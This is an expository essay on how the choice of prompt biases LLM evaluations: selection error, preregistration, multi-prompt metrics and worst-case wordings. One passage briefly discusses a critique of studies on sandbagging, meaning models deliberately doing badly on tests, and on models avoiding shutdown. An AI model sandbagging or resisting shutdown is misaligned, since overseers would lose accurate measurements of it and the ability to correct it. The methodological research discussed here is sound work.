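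Results from a default prompt sometimes hold up when the prompt is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests how models choose between protecting a living being and an object, such as a dog and a watercolour left in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 of its prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in four models. This makes its results more credible, because they apparently didn't depend on the original wording.

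### What a control prompt has to do

A control prompt should differ from the test prompt only in the feature under study, but a plain default often lacks several other features too. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gave models the same 20 tasks, many of them harmful requests, with one of three introductions. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time when the introduction mentioned an internal safety evaluation and 47.5% when it called the task a standalone request. A reader who saw only those two results would naturally attribute the full 11.8-point difference to the mention of an evaluation.

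But the model also refused 55.0% of the time when the introduction mentioned a live user. Most of the increase therefore appeared without any mention of an evaluation, and the remaining 4.3 points were not statistically significant. Burnat and Davidson wrote two paraphrases of every task, so they could compare the effect of the introduction with that of rewording, but they left that comparison to a larger study. Their results for other models changed when they used a different judge.

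The control should also rule out the most ordinary explanation for a result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In that study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and compared the results with those from a prompt asking for correct answers. The difference could simply show that models follow instructions.

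Summerfield and colleagues suggest a better control for studies in which a model receives conflicting instructions about shutting down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over shutdown, its wavering is not evidence that it wants to avoid shutdown.

The number of controls a study needs depends on the size of the effect and the conclusion researchers want to draw. When an edit flips 87% of answers, a single default is enough to show that the edit had an effect. For an effect of a few points, researchers need several paraphrases of similar length to estimate how much the answers would have changed anyway, since one paraphrase can be as unusual as the default. To claim a bias against a particular group, they also need to test whether the changes go in the same direction.

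## Prompts chosen after seeing the results

A researcher whose default prompt works badly will want to rewrite it. If they check each revision against the test scores, they may fit the prompt to those particular questions, and the final score will then be higher than the model would get on new ones. Never revising the prompt avoids this problem.

Tom Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, relates the problem to the old machine learning rule that researchers should use the test set only once, after all development is finished. In practice, researchers who get a disappointing first result tend to change something and run the test again. They used to have a limited number of numerical settings to adjust, but they can reword a prompt in endless ways. Small edits made over days or weeks can add up to a prompt that suits the test questions unusually well, even if the researcher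 never meant to cheat.

Publishing the final prompt doesn't reveal how it was chosen. Silver wrote two prompts that asked GPT-4.1 to solve ten planning tasks from Miconic, a standard problem in which an elevator must take passengers to their floors. One told the model it was an AI planner, asked for step-by-step reasoning and showed the output format. The other asked it to tell a story in which each action unfolds, and then to list the actions. Silver had revised one prompt to raise the score and the other to lower it. The planner prompt scored 30% and the story prompt 80%, but a reviewer who saw either prompt in a paper couldn't tell whether it had been revised to raise or lower the score.

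Ten tasks are too few to establish that the story prompt is much better. Even if it solved the planner prompt's three tasks and five more, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in 16 if the prompts were equally good, and Silver was looking for extremes. The example works whether the difference is real or due to chance, since a reader couldn't detect either from the text of the prompts.

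### How much better the best prompt looks

The luck involved can be calculated. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with every one of them. Each score then has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. Some prompts will score above 70% and some below, and the evaluator keeps the highest. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is 5 points. The evaluator would report about 75% for a prompt that is no better than the other nine. This is selection error, which statisticians also call the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of prompts: the best of 100 would look about 8 points too good.

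The errors would be independent only if the prompts' mistakes had nothing to do with each other. When all ten prompts face the same 200 questions, an easy set of questions raises all the scores together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. A prompt can get ahead only on questions where the prompts get different marks. If two equally good prompts get different marks on a share $c$ of the $n$ questions, the standard error that matters for selection is

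$$\sigma_{\text{shared}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{2n}}$$

With unrelated mistakes and 70% accuracy, two prompts would differ on 42% of the questions, and the formula gives 3.2 points again. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted how many marks changed between an original prompt and an optimized one. The last column below applies their counts to the example of ten prompts and 200 questions:

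| Case | Marks that differ | Best of ten looks too good by |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 42% | 5.0 points |
| Legal questions on hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 35% | 4.5 points |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 14% | 2.9 points |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 1.9 points |

So far the prompts have been equally good, and the winner's lead has been pure illusion. Usually some prompts really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two parts with a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much of a parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the luck has a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is

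$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

When $s$ and $e$ are both 2 points, the best of ten prompts will score about 4.4 points above average. Half of that lead is real and would persist on new questions. More test questions reduce $e$ but not $s$, so on a long test most of the lead is real.

Hu and Tang also measured how much choosing prompts by their scores inflates those scores. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of selection questions, and used 600 other questions to measure true accuracy. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. They found the same problem with GEPA, one of the optimizers from the HELM comparison. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's apparent gain at sorting questions by type was 38.8 points, but its real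 gain was 19.2. At sorting bank customers' queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

Larger question sets give much smaller errors. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts for 11 open models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of that gap is the winner's real advantage, because the reference is a mixture of the shortlisted prompts in which a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 10% more weight. They also picked winners on one part of the questions and scored them on the rest, which lowered the average result by only 0.7 to 0.9 points. This drop is probably closer to the selection error.

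An optimizer that reads the test questions can inflate accuracy more than one that only compares scores, because it can write hints into the prompt. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimizer got the test questions as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

A leaderboard still has selection error when nobody refines the prompts, because readers pick out the top model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that the two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified, at 79.2%, score 0.9 points too high for this reason. That is more than the median gain of 0.8 points across the 13 times the benchmark's record rose in 2025.

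### Wrong conclusions without any fiddling

A researcher who picks one reasonable prompt and keeps it avoids the danger of selection, but not every danger. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how safe this approach is in social science, where researchers have models label texts and then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

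A configuration $\phi$ is a choice of model, prompt and settings. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct conclusion and $\hat\theta(\phi)$ the conclusion that a configuration leads to. Baumann and colleagues define the risk of LLM hacking as the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives a wrong conclusion:

$$\text{risk} = \Pr_{\phi}\big[\hat\theta(\phi) \neq \theta^*\big]$$

Hacking is feasible if at least one configuration gives the wrong conclusion that somebody wants. If two of five reasonable configurations produce a false effect, a researcher who picks one at random has a 40% risk of getting it, and a dishonest researcher can be certain of getting it by choosing one of those two. The term "hacking" covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation.

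They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's risk was 31.2%, the average of its error rates for hypotheses with and without a real effect. Where there was no effect, its labels gave a significant result 26.3% of the time. Where there was an effect, its labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed its direction 4.3% of the time.

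These rates probably overstate how often a study would be badly wrong. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as correct if it is also significant with human labels, and errors were most common where the human result was near the significance threshold. In those cases, a few different labels can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimated effect much. The rates also include model errors that the prompt didn't cause.

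For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, someone deliberately hacking the results could find a combination of model and prompt that produced a false one. That search covered all 18 models, so the figure doesn't measure how often rewording the prompt for a single model would be enough. With only the seven best models, it was 69.7%.

Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. This is weak evidence that the prompt hardly matters, because they measured only whether a prompt had examples and how detailed it was, and their whole analysis explained just 15% of the variation. If a prompt improved labelling accuracy, they also attributed the benefit to accuracy rather than to the prompt.

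In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), 67.5% of texts took the "against" side on abortion, according to human labels. A Mistral model's estimate was 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A researcher could have chosen either prompt in good faith, without trying any others, and been far off. Comparing each prompt's results with some human labels first would have helped.

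### How researchers justify their prompts

In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) liken revising prompts until the output supports a hypothesis to p-hacking, where researchers try different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. They call the systematic version PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". The paper is an opinion piece and does not measure how common the practice is. Kosch and Feger mainly advise against using language models for most data analysis.

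Readers of published studies often can't tell whether a prompt was chosen after seeing the results. In the flagship journals that Desai and colleagues reviewed, researchers justified their prompts in three main ways. Some followed the instructions written for human annotators, though a model may not interpret these as a person would. Others reused a prompt or technique from earlier work, which may not suit a new task. The rest compared a few prompts of their own, which finds the best of those few but not necessarily one that is good in general. Researchers reported no validation for eight of the 50 measurement tasks, and for some others they checked very small samples, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. If a model's labels match people's on 80% of 50 posts, the standard error is almost six percentage points, so a researcher who tried several prompts on that sample would have a good chance of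 picking one that scored well by luck.

### Separate questions for choosing and for reporting

The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on validation questions and report its score on separate test questions, as the International Network advises. Silver recommends this too, and objects only to revising prompts on the test set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this separation serves a different purpose than in ordinary machine learning. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from the questions, but choosing the prompt on the test questions would still bias the score.

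Measuring the reported score on separate test questions keeps the choice of prompt from inflating it, even if that choice was poor. Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer, which used about 25 validation questions for most tasks, raised validation scores by an average of 7.9 points and test scores by 5.2. In three of the 12 runs where the validation score improved, the test score fell.

With too few validation questions, the choice of prompt is close to random. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 66.7% on 24 examples but were 8.3 points apart on 120 new ones. If one prompt is right and the other wrong on 14% of questions, as on MMLU, about 600 questions are needed for a true difference of three points to be twice its standard error. Few researchers who label their own texts can set aside that many labelled examples for validation.

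Refinement doesn't always lead to overfitting. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes and found that agreement between prompts changed little on 150 held-out notes. Agreement is not accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence that the prompts still gave correct answers.

The separation is also lost if researchers look at the test score, revise the prompt and test again. Hidden test sets, which Silver also recommends, make this harder. Without a hidden set, researchers can save a small number of questions for the end. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about six points, as much as the gain from many prompts.

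### Records and preregistration

A record of every prompt tried gives readers a rough idea of the selection error, since the best of 100 prompts deserves more suspicion than the best of three. But informal revision is hard to record, and Silver admits to having no good way to report a process of varying the words until they worked.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that covers the exact prompt, the model version, the rules for discarding answers and the number of prompts tried in pilot tests. To show the need for it, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect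 in the opposite direction. A researcher could even find three models that all showed anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check.

Some economists object that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are this cheap and quick, because a hidden search is easier. But it is also easy to run such an experiment first and preregister it afterwards. The template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't collected any data, and nobody can check whether that's true.

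Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoid this problem by requiring a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers settle the prompt and analysis on current models, preregister them with a list of eligible future models, and run the study on the first of these to be released. For their set of four companies, the median wait would have been about ten days.

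They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and a configuration counted as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of them as AI-written. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and a configuration counted as a hack if it led the model to choose the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, the hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the part they had preregistered, it failed in six of seven cases.

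Chance could explain most of the diary hacks. Someone tossing a coin 100 times would get at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, and statistical significance would require 59. In the published results, 24% of all valid diary runs reached 53%, and 27% of the hacks succeeded again on the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. For the reviews, 12% of all runs crossed the threshold but 26% of the hacks succeeded again, so some of those configurations probably did push models towards the wrong answer.

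The protocol is useful in both cases because it prevents researchers from selecting the result they report. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, so waiting for a newer model without committing to a prompt would not have been enough. Benchmark evaluators could similarly refine a prompt on existing models and freeze it before the next release, though the prompt might then suit older models better.

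### What an untouched prompt still gets wrong

Preregistering a prompt or leaving a default prompt alone prevents a search for better results, but neither makes the prompt a good one. Vaccaro accepts that any single preregistered design is arbitrary and suggests that researchers commit in advance to a set of prompts and a rule for combining the results.

An unrefined prompt therefore avoids selection error but still has the error that comes from choosing a prompt arbitrarily. A longer test reduces only the selection error. In the example with ten equally good prompts and independent errors, selection adds 5 points to the score on 200 questions but only about 1 point on 5,000. If the true accuracies of equivalent prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, a prompt picked without testing will typically be about 2 points from their average on either test.

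## Testing on many prompts and reporting the spread

An evaluator can reduce the error from an arbitrary prompt by testing with several prompts and averaging the scores. If scores on equivalent prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 16 randomly chosen prompts will typically be about half a point from the true average. But the average isn't always the right number to report. A company that will write one good prompt and keep it only needs to know how the model does with that prompt, and a hospital may care most about the lowest score.

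### Matching the number to the purpose

For typical use, the right measure is the average score over the prompts people send, weighted by how common each one is. An evaluator can estimate this without running the full test on every prompt by drawing a new prompt at random for each question. Mizrahi and colleagues did this with four OpenAI models to save money, and repeated the draw 20 times.

Even drawing just one random prompt for each question works well. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 points. An ordinary test that uses one prompt throughout has the same error from the questions, plus error from the choice of prompt. If accuracy varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total error is $\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.5$ points. Random prompts therefore cut the error by more than half for the same number of answers. However, each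 prompt gets only a few questions, so the results show little about the spread.

Evaluators need the best prompt's score to find out what a model can do with a good prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues searched for the best prompt in stages, trying all the instructions on ten questions, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. They advise developers to confirm the chosen prompt on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changed with the evaluation conditions, especially when the budget was small.

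To measure reliability, evaluators can report the minimum score or a low quantile, such as the score that only 5% of prompts fall below. The minimum can only fall as an evaluator adds prompts, so two minimums are comparable only if they come from the same number of prompts. A quantile stabilizes as prompts are added. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 5% quantile as what a user with no knowledge of prompting might get, the median as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. If the prompts are all simple rewordings, the 95% quantile may understate what an expert could achieve, since an expert would also try worked examples or a different method.

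### Four metrics and two models

Mizrahi and colleagues define four metrics for a set $P$ of prompts, with scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{MaxP} = \max_{p \in P} S(m,p), \qquad \text{AvgP} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} S(m,p)$$

$$\text{Sat} = 1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}), \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{Sat} \times \text{MaxP}$$

"State of What Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation" recommends a model's maximum score across prompts for developers who will build one application around a fixed prompt, and its average score for developers presenting a new model. For choosing a model for many applications at once, such as a general chatbot, it recommends the combined performance score (CPS), which multiplies the maximum by a measure called saturation. Saturation is close to 1 if the model does almost as well on average as it does with its best prompt.

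Suppose model A scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 with five prompts, and model B scores 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66:

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Saturation | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Combined score | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.66 |

A is better for a team that will find the first prompt and keep using it, and B is better for nearly everyone else.

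A real model's maximum and average scores across prompts can differ even more. On a task of picking the word that rhymes, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest maximum, 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Guessing between the task's two words would score 0.5, so with most prompts the models probably failed to answer in a form the grading program recognised.

The combined score, $\text{MaxP} \times (1 - \text{MaxP} + \text{AvgP})$, can fall when a model's maximum rises. For a fixed average, this happens once the maximum exceeds $(1 + \text{AvgP})/2$. A model with an average of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.75 gets 0.56, while one with the same average and a maximum of 0.95 gets 0.52. The second model ranks lower even though it is at least as good for any user who cares about the best or the average prompt. Reporting the maximum and the average separately avoids this.

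### Estimating the spread from a few answers

Measuring the whole spread directly with 100 templates and MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions requires about 1.4 million answers from each model. PromptEval, a method Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the scores of all 100 templates from about 2% of those answers, or about as many as two ordinary test runs produce.

The program first assigns questions to templates. It repeatedly pairs one of the least-used templates with one of the least-used questions, so that all templates are used about equally often, as are all questions.

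It then fits a model of the marks. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to question $j$ under template $i$ is right. The probability of a right answer is

$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ measures how much the template helps and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in the place of students. A handful of answers gives only a rough idea of $\theta_i$, so the fuller version of PromptEval predicts it from features of the template, such as colons, line breaks or a numerical summary of its meaning. Similar templates can then share information.

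The estimated score of template $i$ combines the marks it received with predictions for the questions it never met:

$$\hat{S}_i = \lambda_i\,\bar{Y}_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\bar{\mu}_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the share of questions that the program ran with template $i$, $\bar{Y}_i$ is the average mark on them, and $\bar{\mu}_i$ is the average predicted probability for the rest. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and the model gets 15 right out of the 20 run with one template. If those 20 were fairly easy, the average prediction for the other 80 might be only 65%, and the estimate is $0.2 \times 75 + 0.8 \times 65 = 67\%$ instead of 75%. Sorting the estimates for all 100 templates gives the median and any other quantile.

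Polo and colleagues measured the error by sorting the true and estimated scores and averaging the distance between scores of the same rank. They found that 200 answers per dataset were enough to estimate the median accurately, but extreme quantiles usually needed more. Evaluators need those extremes to assess reliability and to estimate how well a model does with its best prompt.

They also ran 15 open models on MMLU with each of 100 templates. Averaged over the 57 subjects, the choice of template made little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the best and worst templates were about 10 points apart for most models.

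Much of that 10-point spread could be luck. An average subject has about 250 questions, and in an earlier example, switching between two prompts changed whether GPT-4o mini's answer was marked correct on 14% of MMLU questions. If equally good templates differed as often here, each score would have a standard error of 1.7 points from these differences alone, and the best and worst of 100 templates would be about 8 points apart. This luck averages out over 57 subjects, which fits the small overall spread. One default template is therefore probably enough to find the best of these models on MMLU as a whole, but not to show that a model is better at law than at chemistry.

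Newer methods get by with even fewer answers. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, drop the question difficulties and count only how many answers each template got right. If template $i$ got $y_i$ of $n_i$ questions right, they assume

$$y_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \pi_i), \qquad \pi_i \sim \sum_h w_h\, \text{Beta}(a_h, b_h)$$

The first part describes luck, and the second uses a weighted mix of up to four Beta distributions to describe real differences between templates. Luck needs its own term because, if 300 answers are spread over 100 templates, each template gets only three questions. Its raw score can then only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the templates would look very different even if they were all equally good.

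With 300 answers per model and MMLU subject, this method had an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the version of PromptEval that uses no template features. It was more accurate than that version at every budget on all three benchmarks tested. The version with features was still more accurate on BIG-bench Hard and with larger budgets on MMLU. With an error of 3.7 points, 300 answers show roughly where the scores lie, but they are too few to measure a spread as narrow as a 10-point range over 100 templates, which implies a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

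### The worst prompt for every question

A user who asks one question has only one prompt, and a good average over other wordings doesn't help if that prompt fails. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, therefore looked for the worst wording of each request separately. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of every request in a small version of AlpacaEval, and people checked and corrected them. A GPT-4 Turbo judge then estimated how likely each answer was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own. These are the average win rates, in percent, for three of their seven models:

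| Model | Original | Average | Worst of 11 | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |

The models are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but newer studies still cite the 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-chat, between 9.4% and 54.9%. Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request, so the gap is not a difference between two styles of prompt. The model would score 9.4% only for a user who happened to choose the worst wording every time.

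Templates with the same average score can get different questions right, so the gap between templates' average scores can be much smaller than the gap between their results on single questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared the two gaps for four small models on 11 datasets. On average, the gap between average scores was 54% smaller than the gap on single questions. A report that gives only the best and worst templates' average scores therefore leaves out much of what individual users experience.

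The gap within questions also includes luck. If each answer had a 30% chance of winning however the user worded the request, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 11 answers won and almost no chance that all 11 did. The judge in this test gave probabilities rather than wins and losses, which makes the effect smaller. Measuring how much of the 45 points comes from the wording would still require repeated answers to the same wording.

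Cao and colleagues also tried and failed to predict which wording would be worst. A classifier that used the model's hidden states did little better than chance. When they showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to a better answer, it picked the right one 59% of the time. The other three models were right close to 50% of the time.

They report that models from the same family agreed moderately on which wordings were good. Kendall's $W$ was 0.44 for three Llama models and 0.55 for two Gemma models, but only 0.24 for all seven models. These values are not comparable, because unrelated rankings from $M$ models give an average $W$ of $1/M$, which is already 0.5 for two models. The average rank correlation between two models corrects for this:

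$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{M\,W - 1}{M - 1}$$

Agreement was 0.16 for the Llama models, 0.10 for the Gemma models and 0.11 for all seven. These values are all weak, so an evaluator could not have found one model's bad prompts by testing another model in the same family.

### Looking for the ceiling

Some safety evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The average prompt is a poor guide here, because the person to worry about may try thousands of prompts and needs only one that works. Evaluators therefore want the ceiling, the best score that any prompt could achieve. They can only measure the best score among the prompts they tried:

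$$\max_{p \in P} S(m,p) \;\le\; \sup_{\text{all } p} S(m,p)$$

A confirmed success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure shows only that the prompts tested didn't work, which is very little evidence that the model lacks the capability if those prompts were unrefined.

The best score rises as more wordings are tried. For Llama-2-70B-chat, Cao and colleagues calculated that the average best win rate was 29.2% with one wording, 37.3% with two, 47.6% with five, 54.1% with ten and 54.9% with 11. Because the gains shrink, they conclude that 11 wordings are enough to show the variability. But these wordings were all paraphrases, and adding worked examples, tools or step-by-step instructions could raise the best score further.

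Random sampling can give a limited guarantee. If 300 randomly drawn prompts all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts from that source would succeed. But if one prompt in 1,000 works, an evaluator who tries 300 would find no working prompt 74% of the time, while someone who tries 1,000 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A determined attacker would do better by building on prompts that almost worked.

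Even if the best prompt found has been confirmed on fresh questions, an untested prompt might score higher. An evaluator can therefore only report the confirmed score as a lower bound on the model's ability, along with how many prompts and which search methods were tried and whether the score was still rising when the search ended. A decision about releasing the model then needs a safety margin, which should be larger after a short search.

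### Making models less sensitive

One way to make the choice of prompt matter less is to combine several wordings while the model writes. Cao and colleagues averaged the next-token probabilities over all 11 wordings of a request. Llama-2-70B-chat then had a win rate of 31.4%, close to its original 32.2%. But Llama-2-13B-chat fell to 17.3%, below its average of 24.0%, and the method takes several times as much computation.

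A team can also look for a prompt that still works after small changes. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, did this for tasks such as reading a patient's type of multiple sclerosis from medical notes. Their optimizer scores a prompt by

$$J(p) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\,F(p) + \lambda_{\text{stab}}\,S_{\text{stab}}(p)$$

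where $F$ is accuracy and $S_{\text{stab}}$ is, for example, minus the share of answers that change when a language model paraphrases the prompt. They found that an accurate prompt was not always a stable one. Giving both terms equal weight reduced the share of changed answers, sometimes at a modest cost in accuracy. This suits hospitals well, since local staff often adjust the prompt after the vendor has tested it.

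Sadrieh tried to remove the sensitivity through training. The usual approach is to fine-tune a model on several wordings of each instruction. For every example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter, and averages the gradients over the wordings. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. If the directions were random, five wordings would produce such conflicts for 94% of the parameters.

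Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts for each parameter. It sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient values to zero, adds up the rest to see whether the total is positive or negative, and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give +0.6, +0.3 and -0.5, the ordinary average is 0.13. Prompt-TIES leaves out the -0.5 and uses 0.45.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks and templates. The main measure was how much the score on a single question varied between templates. It excluded questions a model never solved, because always being wrong would otherwise count as stability. Prompt-TIES and a similar method roughly halved this variance for the two small models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The 1-billion model lost some accuracy, but the smaller one didn't.

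The advantage disappeared for the two models with 8 billion parameters. To save computation, Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA is the cause, but these models were also larger than the others, so the experiment can't show whether size or training method was responsible. Mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but didn't make them more consistent.

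The gap between the best and worst template was still 34% to 57% of the average score in every case, so a model that averaged 60 would have a gap of 20 to 34 points. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which counted words shared with the correct answer. The gap shrank for all four models when Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. The tests also mostly required short answers and contained no typos, so they provide little evidence about long texts or careless typing.

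Training on many wordings helped more with templates the model had seen in training than with new ones. If evaluators publish their prompts, a developer could train on them and narrow the reported spread without making the model equally robust to what users type. Keeping some prompts secret until after the test would reveal the difference.

### Somebody chooses the set of prompts too

Polo and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to testing on many prompts, which is that choosing the set replaces choosing a single prompt as the key problem. They reply that each individual choice matters less when there are many prompts. This is right if the prompts' errors are independent, but not if all the prompts share a bias. Let $b$ be the shared bias, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between prompts and $k$ the number of prompts. The typical error of the average is then

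$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

If scores have a bias of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4 across prompts, the typical error is 4.5 points with one prompt and 2.04 points when averaging over 100. Most of the benefit comes from the first 20 or so prompts, and adding more cannot bring the typical error below 2 points.

When one language model writes all the prompts, they are likely to share a bias, because that model's wording may be easier for other models than users' own, as GPT-4o's may have been in Brittlebench. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, Qwen3 14B wrote 2,128 of the 2,131 prompts used to test rewordings. It was also one of the two judges that graded the answers, so any bias toward its own phrasing could have affected the scores twice. The other judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the same answers, so the evaluators can at least check whether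 the two agree.

The best remedy is to include prompts from different sources, such as logs of real requests, several human writers and more than one language model, and to report each group separately. If the models rank in the same order in every group, the objection is much weaker for that ranking. If they don't, readers learn that the ranking depends on who wrote the prompts. Suppose a model averages 74 on 20 prompts written by a language model and 68 on 20 written by users. The overall average of 71 describes neither group, and a reader who cares only about users should use the 68.

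Readers can make this correction only if they know what went into the average. Evaluators should therefore publish every prompt with its source, weight and score, along with any instructions they gave to a model that wrote prompts. They should also list the prompts they rejected and explain why, because removing prompts that produced strange results is an easy way to narrow the spread. Marks for each question under each prompt are even more useful, because others can use them to calculate a different statistic or apply a different grader. If an LLM judge did the grading, evaluators should publish its prompt too.

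*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open models with five kinds of prompt, using 500 questions for each combination of model, dataset and prompt. It reports the spread as the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy, but leaves out the prompt that changed the answer format. The researchers explain that on one benchmark this prompt mainly caused trouble for the grading program. A critic could argue that users change the format too, and that the exclusion makes the models look more robust than they are. Because the researchers released the templates and raw results, the critic can include the fifth prompt and recalculate the spread.
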